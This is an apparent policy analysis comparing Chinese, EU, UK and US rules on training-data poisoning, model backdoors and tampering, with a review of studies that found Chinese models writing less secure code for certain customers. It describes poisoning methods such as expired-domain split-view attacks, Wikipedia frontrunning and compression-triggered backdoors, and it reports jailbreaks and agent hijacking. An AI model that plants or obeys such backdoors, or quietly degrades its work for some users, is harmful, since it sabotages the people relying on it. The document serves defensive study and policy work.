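*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the American reference text on attacks. It sorts attacks into types and reviews the defences against each. The report comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance.

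*AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It also consists of recommendations, though a government customer could write parts of it into a contract.

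The EU's AI Act is binding. Its key provision on this subject, Article 15(5), will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to protect those systems against data poisoning and tampering with their pre-trained components. The provision appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

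The EU has postponed this duty. It was due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

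One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies would have had to meet Article 15 without an agreed explanation of how to do so. The standard meant to help, prEN 18282, is a draft. Its scope statement, in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word, so it gives little idea of what tests companies will face.

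Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act, its developer must also give it adequate cybersecurity protection. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

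The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body independent of the EU, turned it into a technical specification that April and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from British and American cyber agencies.

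The standard itself, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this does not oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows the standard can't assume that it has met the AI Act.

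EN 304 223 and GB/T 45654 are both voluntary standards with many "shall" clauses. But Chinese chatbot providers must go through a registration procedure that draws on GB/T 45654, and EN 304 223 isn't tied to any similar procedure.

### What each text calls poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning broadly, as any attack during the training stage. They divide it into four kinds:

- *Availability poisoning* makes the whole model worse, like the rival who marks spam as harmless.
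- *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs, without a trigger.
- *Backdoor poisoning* teaches the model to respond to a trigger.
- *Model poisoning* means modifying the model directly, which is a form of model tampering.

The poisoning clause in GB/T 45652 covers the first three fairly well. Its "large quantity" of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data is availability poisoning, and its data "with specific features" could be either of the other two. The Chinese drafters and NIST also agree that crude availability attacks take a lot of data. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who simply flips labels may need to alter a large percentage of the samples.

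The Chinese wording fits "clean-label" poisoning less well. In this kind of attack, the attacker supplies examples but can't choose their labels. For instance, someone might submit specially built files to a service where antivirus software labels them automatically. Every label could be correct and the files could be relevant, so only the phrase about specific features would cover the attack.

The AI Act uses the same terms slightly differently. It uses "data poisoning" for manipulation of the training dataset and "model poisoning" for manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. If a company downloaded and fine-tuned an open-weight model that contained a backdoor, the backdoor would count as model poisoning in the EU. In China it would come under the backdoor clause of GB/T 45654, because GB/T 45652 covers only data.

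ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. This is close to the Sichuan association's definition and clearer than anything in the Chinese national standards. However, ETSI's EN 304 223 never uses the word "backdoor".

The allied guidance uses the term most broadly. NSA counts deliberately inserted false information, or disinformation, as a form of data poisoning, much as China's Ministry of State Security does. This is reasonable if someone plants the falsehoods in training data. The ministry's warnings went on to cover falsehoods that a chatbot looks up, which NIST treats separately. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an attacker who controls training data from one who controls "resources", such as web pages, that a model reads while answering. The invented wristband reviews would belong in the second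 group.

### Records of where data came from

GB/T 45652 requires providers to keep the URL of each web page they collect, but not the date. The ETSI standard requires developers to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from, and recommends that the record include at least the URL and the date and time. The stated reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". With dated records, they can check whether a reported attack reached their own data.

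A date in the developer's record would help with an attack that the NSA calls split-view poisoning. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the content separately, and some of the domains expire. Suppose a list includes a programming forum that closed in 2024. An attacker buys the domain, posts a tutorial with an odd comment and a security hole, and waits for the next developer to download it. The developer's record shows a genuine URL from a well-known dataset, so it would meet the Chinese requirement.

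NSA reports that $1,000 often buys enough expired domains to poison a dataset effectively, and that $60 was enough in one case. The guidance recommends that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each item, and that developers discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This works very well when a page has been replaced, but it can't help if the original page was poisoned.

In a related attack called frontrunning, an attacker makes a false edit to Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly text snapshots, which can preserve the edit even if an editor reverses it an hour later. The guidance suggests taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. Only Wikipedia can make these changes, and no rule for AI developers in China or the West would require it to.

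Pages collected straight from the web are harder to verify, since nobody has made an original copy to hash. The NSA suggests trusting a piece of data only if it appears on many different sites. That could defeat a single planted page, but GEO firms already publish the same claims on dozens of sites to make them look widely supported. The NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it properly. If developers took this literally, only a few large companies could train on the open web.

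The NSA also recommends a signed database that users can add to but not alter, in which people sign each change they make to the data. This would help against the dishonest annotator, because even an administrator would find it hard to change the record without leaving a trace.

The AI Act is vaguer about method. Under Article 10, a provider's data governance has to cover how it collected its data and where the data came from, but the Act doesn't mention URLs, dates or hashes. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market, so an investigator could use it as a starting point long after an incident.

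### Looking for poison and for backdoors

Article 15(5) of the AI Act calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning, but only "where appropriate". A provider that trains only on its own factory's sensor readings might argue that detection isn't appropriate, but that argument would be difficult for a provider that trains on web pages. The Act also requires providers to test a system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, so it could set a minimum detection rate for planted samples or ignore poisoning and measure only accuracy.

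The EU code for general-purpose models is more direct. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign it commit to checking training data for signs of tampering, as part of their protection against sabotage. This commitment resembles the optional item in GB/T 45652. It applies to far fewer companies, but they include some of the largest Western developers. A signatory that ignored it would have to show the Commission another way of meeting its legal duty.

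ETSI requires developers, operators and those who manage data to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs, but doesn't specify which checks. NSA recommends looking for statistically unusual data and cleaning the data before every round of training, and concedes that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, developers should be able to show test results for their filters. The Chinese assessment of poisoned data doesn't include this, since the assessor only reads the system logs.

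Some of the allied advice is outdated. It recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents implanted a backdoor regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. Adding clean data still makes sense against false medical articles, because accurate text can offset the false claims, but not against a backdoor with a secret trigger.

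The guidance also suggests using the speed of a change in a model's performance to tell an attack from ordinary drift. A gradual decline probably means the world has changed since the model was trained, while a sudden change may mean someone has interfered. This monitoring would miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet.

No Western text explicitly requires a company to search a model for backdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues help explain why. They describe several search methods. In one, a tester tries to reconstruct the trigger by looking for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. In another, the tester trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which requires first training thousands of example models. That is feasible for small image classifiers but far too expensive for large language models. Most of the defences they review were built for image classifiers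 and assume a fixed trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign.

There may also be theoretical limits to detecting backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. Other work describes backdoors that are mathematically undetectable, though nobody knows whether attackers could use them in practice.

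Compression creates another problem. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that the model can run on a phone or a cheaper server. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed. A provider could inspect the original, find nothing, and release a dangerous compressed version. GB/T 45654 calls for inspecting "the model" without specifying which version, though the sensible reading is that it means the version users will get.

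As a fallback for when inspection fails, NIST's report suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage it can do. For a coding assistant, this could mean running all the code it writes through a security scanner and requiring approval before it changes a live system. The Chinese backdoor clause includes no such fallback. It lists ways to repair a model, but a provider can use them only after finding a problem.

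### Hashes and signatures for models

ETSI's EN 304 223 has the best Western rule on tampering. It requires developers who share model components to release hashes so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. It also requires developers, operators and data managers to have processes for authenticating their assets. Together, these clauses should lead a company to compare a downloaded model with the developer's original. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 contains neither requirement.

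The ETSI standard doesn't require signatures, so it gives little protection against someone who takes over a developer's website. It also acknowledges that some provisions apply less fully to open-source models. This is a problem because these are the models that strangers most often copy and re-upload.

Industry guidance goes a little further. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "data and model poisoning" in its 2025 top ten for language model applications. It recommends getting models from verifiable sources and checking them with signatures and file hashes. It also encourages companies to keep an inventory of the models and datasets in their products. ETSI cites another OWASP project as a reference for most of its principles, so some of this practice already appears in a formal standard.

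The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI protects model weights mainly against theft. Signatories encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every place they store them. These measures also make tampering inside the company harder, but they don't help a customer who downloads a released model from the wrong page.

### The requirements side by side

The table covers national and international texts as they stood in early December 2026. A standard's "shall" and "should" clauses apply only to organisations that follow it.

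| | China | EU | UK code and EN 304 223 | US and allied guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of poisoning | GB/T 45652 describes two attacks without defining the term | Manipulating the training dataset; tampered pre-trained components are "model poisoning" | Putting malicious data into training datasets | NIST: any attack during training. Allied guidance: maliciously modified data, including planted falsehoods |
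| Who is covered | Public generative AI services; binding poisoning duty for companion chatbots only | High-risk systems from December 2027; general-purpose model developers already | Anyone who develops or runs AI for actual use | Anyone who chooses to follow it |
| Data provenance | *Shall* keep URLs; no date for web pages | Must have practices covering the origin of data | *Shall* document sources; *should* record URL and date | Signed, append-only records recommended |
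| Duty to detect poison | Optional item in GB/T 45652 | Measures to detect it "where appropriate" | *Shall* check and sanitise data | Anomaly detection recommended |
| Duty to inspect for backdoors | *Shall* inspect regularly | Not explicit, but detecting "model poisoning" may require it | Not explicit; *shall* re-run evaluations on released models | None; NIST reviews the methods |
| Hashing or signing of weights | None | None in Article 15 | *Shall* release hashes of shared model components | Mostly for data rather than weights |
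| Numerical tests | Many for content, none for poison or backdoors | Provider sets its own thresholds | None | None |
| Enforcement | Filing; fines up to 1 million yuan for breaching the training data article of the network data regulations | Fines up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

### A downloaded model with a backdoor

Suppose a small firm downloads a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered and uploaded to an unofficial page. The altered model ranks an applicant first if their CV contains a certain odd phrase. The firm fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old job applications and launches a public careers chatbot, which advises job seekers and ranks applicants for small employers who upload CVs.

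Fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor, but the firm can't rely on that. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

In China, under GB/T 45654, the firm *shall* inspect the model regularly and deal with any backdoor it finds. The original developer and the person who uploaded the copy have no duties under the standard unless they also run a public service. The firm would probably have to go through full filing and submit an assessment, because it runs its own altered model rather than calling one that another company has filed.

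If the firm skips the inspection, it fails the assessment's item on model training, and the regulator could delay its filing. The standard sets no penalty of its own. A firm that tested the model with fifty strange phrases and recorded the result would probably pass, and the model would go into service with the backdoor still in it. After an applicant exploited the backdoor, regulators might turn to the network data regulations. But the regulations' article on generative AI concerns the security of training data, and here somebody altered the weights before the firm received them.

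**The EU.** Article 15 does not require anyone to check the downloaded model until December 2027. After that, the firm will be the provider of a high-risk system, because the system ranks job applicants and carries the firm's name. Article 15(5) fits this case unusually well because the downloaded model is a pre-trained component used in training. The firm would have to take appropriate measures against tampering, and it would struggle to argue that a file from an unknown uploader needed none.

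In the EU, providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance without an outside body. As in China, this is a weakness, because a firm with a poor test can declare itself compliant. The consequences are heavier in the EU if the backdoor is discovered. The firm would have to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the employers using it, and it could be fined. GB/T 45654 requires prompt repair but doesn't require providers to warn anyone.

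The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the firm launched in October 2027 and changed little, it might avoid Article 15 for years.

The developer of the original model has duties under the rules for general-purpose models, but it didn't make the altered copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on 20,000 job applications would use a tiny fraction of that, so the firm would not take them on.

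**The United States.** Neither the NIST report nor the allied guidance requires anyone to check. NSA advises companies to get assurances from a model's developer that its training data contained no *known* compromised data, and to be cautious with a model that lacks them. But an anonymous uploader could lie, and an honest developer's assurance about the original model wouldn't reveal that somebody had edited the copy.

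The guidance itself has no consequences if nobody checks. A rejected applicant or an employer might sue, and the Federal Trade Commission could act if the firm had falsely advertised that it tested the model for backdoors. Both would rely on general laws about harm and deception, which apply only after the harm or deception has occurred.

EN 304 223 includes the easiest way to catch this attack. If the original developer had published a hash, the firm could compare it with the hash of its download and see within minutes that the files differed. The standard also requires firms to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, but that would probably miss the attack unless a test CV happened to contain the phrase.

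Hashes would not help if the original developer's model already had the backdoor, so they complement inspection. Let *p* be the share of backdoored downloads that somebody altered after release, and *d* the share of backdoors that an inspection finds. If all firms compared hashes and also inspected their models, they would catch

p + (1 − p) · d

With made-up but plausible values of 60 percent for *p* and 30 percent for *d*, hashes alone would catch 60 percent of backdoored models, inspection alone 30 percent, and both together 72 percent. A firm following only the Chinese standard would rely on inspection, which is harder and less reliable.

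### Content control with security added?

One view is that the Chinese rules are a censorship system with some security clauses attached. GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45654 support this view, because they set detailed limits, sample sizes and pass marks for prohibited content but none for poisoned data or backdoors. The only clause on detecting poisoned data is optional.

The history supports it too, since the drafters added poisoning and backdoors only in 2025, to a system that already existed for checking content.

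But the backdoor clause is hard to explain as content control. The careers chatbot with the odd phrase produces nothing subversive or obscene, and ranking an unsuitable applicant first doesn't clearly fall under any of the 31 risks, yet the provider *shall* still look for the backdoor. The rules in GB/T 45674 that separate labellers from reviewers also protect against sabotage, whatever the content. The ban on poisoning in Article 11(2) of the companion chatbot measures does too, and those measures are law.

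Western texts also cover more than security. The AI Act's article on data has more words on bias than on where data came from. NSA's section on statistical bias cites an executive order that requires the US government to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This shows that governments outside China also put their political concerns into guidance on data security. The Chinese system is still very different, because it requires private companies to test their chatbots for political content before offering them to the public.

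The Chinese system measures content control most carefully, which supports the view that it is mainly about censorship. But it also requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors, and a provider that filtered its content perfectly but skipped that inspection would fail the assessment in GB/T 45654.

### Do the Chinese rules go further?

The opposite view is that China is ahead because its providers have to check for backdoors regularly, even when they don't suspect a problem. The main evidence is clause 5.1 c) of GB/T 45654, which covers any public generative AI service, including low-risk ones that Article 15 of the AI Act does not cover. The clause has been in effect since November 2025, more than two years before the first high-risk systems in the EU will have to comply with that article.

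Western rules and standards also require checks before an incident. The AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems before release, and its list of measures starts with preventing and detecting attacks. ETSI requires security testing of every model that developers release to operators or users. The Chinese clause differs because it names backdoors, so a provider can't satisfy it with a general security test that doesn't look for them.

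The Western texts go further in other respects. Under EN 304 223, a company that uses a poorly documented model *shall* justify the choice in writing, add safeguards and share the explanation with its users. If developers find a threat they can't fix, they *shall* tell the operators, who *shall* tell the users. The Chinese standards don't require anyone to pass on such warnings, even though hundreds of registered applications run on models that other companies filed. The maximum fine for breaching Article 15 of the AI Act is more than a hundred times the 1 million yuan that China's network data regulations set for breaches of their article on generative AI training data.

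It is also unclear how much the Chinese inspections achieve. ETSI recommends skilled, independent security testers, whereas an assessor under GB/T 45654 can accept the provider's own records. No Chinese regulator or company seems to have announced a backdoor found by a required inspection. This could mean that the filed models have no backdoors, that companies fix problems quietly, or that the inspections don't work. China has gone further than Western countries in requiring inspections, but there is no public evidence yet that its public chatbots are safer from backdoors than Western ones.

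## Suspicion of hidden behaviour in each other's models

No government seems to have published evidence that a developer in a rival country planted a backdoor in a model it released. American evaluators have found other problems in Chinese open-weight models, including political bias, weak safeguards and, in some experiments, less secure code for certain customers. Chinese officials have accused foreigners of poisoning Chinese models and questioned the chipmaker Nvidia about backdoors, also without publishing proof. The hardest case is political behaviour that Chinese rules require and that developers don't mention to users abroad.

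### The American evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their tasks. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

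The first two results are serious weaknesses, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor gives an advantage to whoever knows the trigger, whereas anyone can hijack an agent that is easily misled. CAISI reported no planted backdoor among its key findings, though tests like these would probably miss one. CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, and in May 2026 NIST put China's best about eight months behind America's in capability, but that comparison doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with them.

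In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that these models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report's main findings include no stronger suggestion of a backdoor. The evidence for the warning, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), is research on insecure code and an assessment of a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu's model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and for about $4,400 testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. These results are a good reason to worry about criminals using the model, but they don't show that Zhipu is hiding anything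 from its users.

The table separates the main American concerns, because each needs a different response.

| Concern | Example | What a company using the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | None made public | Inspect the weights; limit what the model can do. Hashes don't help if the developer is the suspect |
| Political bias | Four times as many misleading Party narratives | Test the model on sensitive subjects; train it further |
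| Weak safeguards | 94 percent compliance after a jailbreak | Add filters; require approval for risky actions |
| Dependence on a supplier | DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one model | Keep a tested substitute |

The House report discusses dependence on Chinese models at length. The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever Beijing decides. Airbnb, for example, runs its customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States. But China could stop releasing new models, and the chairmen say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

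The investigation also found a provenance problem in an American product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the report, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models or test for their known weaknesses couldn't have known that Composer 2 was based on one. The report's 12 recommendations include a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also include barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

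### CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour comes from an American security company. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released that January. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app or website can't explain the results. The experiment worked as follows:

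1. The team wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as web development and cryptography.
2. They told the model who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of this instruction, including one that named no customer.
3. They sent each task with each version five times, making 30,250 requests.
4. A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 answers, and the second model's accuracy at spotting vulnerable code was 91 percent.

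The customer's identity was irrelevant to the tasks, so it should have made no difference. With no customer named, 19 percent of answers contained vulnerable code, but 27.2 percent did when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent. The model also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Sometimes it drew up a detailed plan for the code before declining to write it.

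In a follow-up test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much milder.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 when no customer was named. But some of the difference may come from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarises an earlier Washington Post account of the research, which put the usual rate for industrial control systems at 22.8 percent, or 57 answers out of 250. On that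 comparison, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.228 × 0.772/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Chance explains the whole pattern less well. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and the Post's figure for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State was 42.1 percent. However, CrowdStrike compared about 120 versions with the baseline, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about six would look significant by chance. It doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had selected especially bad results, because it gave no separate rates for Taiwan or Hong Kong.

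CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way in one narrow area changes its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek presumably trained R1 to follow the Party's positions, and R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, then written worse code when a prompt contained them. The Islamic State result fits this explanation, because almost any model would have learned to associate that name with something bad. Deliberate sabotage fits the evidence less well, since the Post reported that the most secure code was for American customers.

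The behaviour has something like a trigger, but there is no sign that anyone implanted it, and it only makes a bad answer more likely. Most backdoors in the research literature are far more reliable. GB/T 45654 doesn't define a backdoor, so it's unclear whether a provider that noticed this pattern in its own model would have to repair it.

Some American commentary went well beyond the evidence. Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the research showed the Party would use "any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, said the findings highlighted a threat of "cyber espionage", although CrowdStrike had not reported any spying.

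DeepSeek didn't answer the Washington Post's request for comment and seems to have made no public reply since. China's foreign ministry has responded to a different accusation, that Chinese companies copied American models by training on their outputs. In September 2026 the ministry called for an end to "unfounded accusations and smears", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

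### Attempts to repeat the result

Two researchers tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and couldn't. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports that trying several versions of the tasks and grading instructions made no difference. The pair also used static analysis, in which software checks code for known types of error, and gersonkroiz saw no difference between two of the triggers and a control. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. In one experiment, the grader judged 85 percent of answers vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also had no security background, and CrowdStrike hadn't published many details of its experimental design.

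Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?*, a larger study from June 2026, measured how much the vulnerability scores of four newer Chinese models and one American model changed when the customer was a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20 percent or less, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18 percent. Kimi had the lowest score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so being Chinese doesn't by itself make a model write bad code.

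Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, states that the models "did not generate backdoors". The study's sample was fairly small, because the models refused so many requests that the researchers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, each combination would have seven or eight scores. The main result also doesn't really replicate the earlier research, in which Americans got the safest code.

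*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a better way to measure the flaws. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same app for storing users' secrets, changing only the customer. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits, so it didn't need another model to judge the code. Apps for an American defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Those for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

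Hirundo next edited the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. If the result holds up, it supports CrowdStrike's theory that the insecure code is a side effect of political training, because a separate, deliberately planted backdoor would be less likely to disappear along with the political answers. But Hirundo sells this editing service and tested only one model. Luria also describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", which neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claimed.

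Another possibility is that almost any change to a prompt affects the code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the effects of typos and rephrased requests, including on a version of Qwen3-Coder. Researchers therefore need to compare "for a Uyghur human rights group" with neutral phrases as well as with no phrase. Booz Allen and Hirundo both did this, using "a local football fanclub website" as one of their controls.

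Together, the studies make it likely that some Chinese models write slightly worse code for some customers. Their results differ on which customers are affected, and none shows that a developer intended the difference.

### Foreign data and Nvidia's chips

China has similar suspicions. The Ministry of State Security has blamed hostile foreign forces for poisoning what Chinese chatbots say, but it has not publicly identified a model in which they planted a backdoor. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China in testimony that Beijing is acutely aware that developers can build their worldview into an AI system or perhaps even trigger it later. Lohn thinks this fear is clear from the rules China sets for its own developers.

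Under TC260-003, the 2024 document on chatbot safety, a provider that needs training data from abroad *shall* combine it reasonably with domestic data. The document doesn't specify a ratio or explain the requirement.

The rule is nearly useless as a defence against backdoors. Adding clean Chinese documents lowers the poisoned share of the data but not the number of poisoned documents, which mattered much more in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Domestic sources can also be poisoned, as the fake wristband reviews on Chinese websites showed.

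Mixing domestic pages with foreign ones works much better against a foreign worldview than against data poisoning. If millions of foreign pages call Taiwan a country, adding millions of domestic pages that call it a province of China will change what the model tends to say. The rule therefore makes more sense as content control than as security. It also helps put Beijing's positions into models that Americans later download.

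On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to have location tracking, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The first point had some basis, since a bill introduced in Congress that May would have required export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

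Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches or spyware either, and argued against adding any because hackers could exploit them. The CAC doesn't seem to have published any technical evidence, and a proposal to require tracking in future chips doesn't show that the H20 already had it. But a customer can't easily verify Nvidia's denial, because a modern chip has billions of transistors.

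Even if the CAC was right, tracking a chip or shutting it down remotely wouldn't have changed any model. To threaten model integrity, a chip would have to do something like secretly alter the weights during training, and the CAC's public complaint included nothing like that. China, like the House chairmen, was partly concerned about dependence. Lohn said Beijing seemed willing to accept shortages to promote Chinese chips, and might fear that a foreign supplier would cut it off in a crisis.

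### When Chinese rules require the behaviour

The 2023 Interim Measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Developers train their models to comply, and the effects of that training remain in the weights they release. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described a Qwen model with "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Luria reports that another Qwen model gave censored or Party-aligned answers to 89.8 percent of politically sensitive questions. A report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model.

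In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of "covertly" manipulating its results to match Party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". It is not obvious that this breaches model integrity, because integrity depends on what the developer meant to release.

The best defence of the developers is that nobody has tampered with their models. DeepSeek presumably meant R1 to give Beijing's view of Taiwan, the rules behind that answer are public, and a user can discover the bias in a minute by asking. American developers also train values and refusals into their models, and they don't publish every training example. If undisclosed values counted as a breach of integrity, hardly any model would pass. Inspectors would then have to argue about politics when they should be looking for sabotage. TC260's experts would also have a case against American companies,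 since their 2023 white paper warned about foreign values in foreign models.

The best argument on the other side is that users of a Chinese model face the same problems as users of a backdoored one. The behaviour appears only when certain subjects come up, ordinary tests can miss it, and there is no setting to turn it off. A small American firm has no particular reason to know about the Interim Measures or which subjects they affect. A user who asks about Taiwan can see a biased answer, but won't learn from it that the model writes weaker code for a Hong Kong democracy group. When a company renames a Chinese model and builds it into a product, the product's users don't even know which country's rules to look up.

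The law is also a weaker excuse than it first appears. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt developers who don't offer such a service. They don't require a company to keep the political training in weights it releases abroad, or forbid it to describe that training. Making a second version without that training would cost money and might be politically awkward, but adding a paragraph about it to the model's documentation would cost almost nothing.

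On balance, I think the required political answers are a failure of disclosure rather than a breach of integrity, because the developer intended them. If "tampering" covered everything a user might dislike, the word would be much less useful for describing sabotage. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the insecure code is a serious bug, because DeepSeek never meant to build a model that wrote worse code for Uyghurs and may not have known that it had. A developer that learns of such a bug should investigate it and warn its users, and DeepSeek has had more than a year to respond.

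## Prospects for shared rules on model integrity

China and the United States could probably agree on a definition of data poisoning and on how developers should sign the models they release. They could also promise not to plant backdoors in each other's models, but nobody could check whether they kept the promise. A 2015 UN norm and a 2020 Chinese proposal both addressed hidden functions in technology, but they have had little visible effect on what intelligence services do.

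### Two earlier attempts

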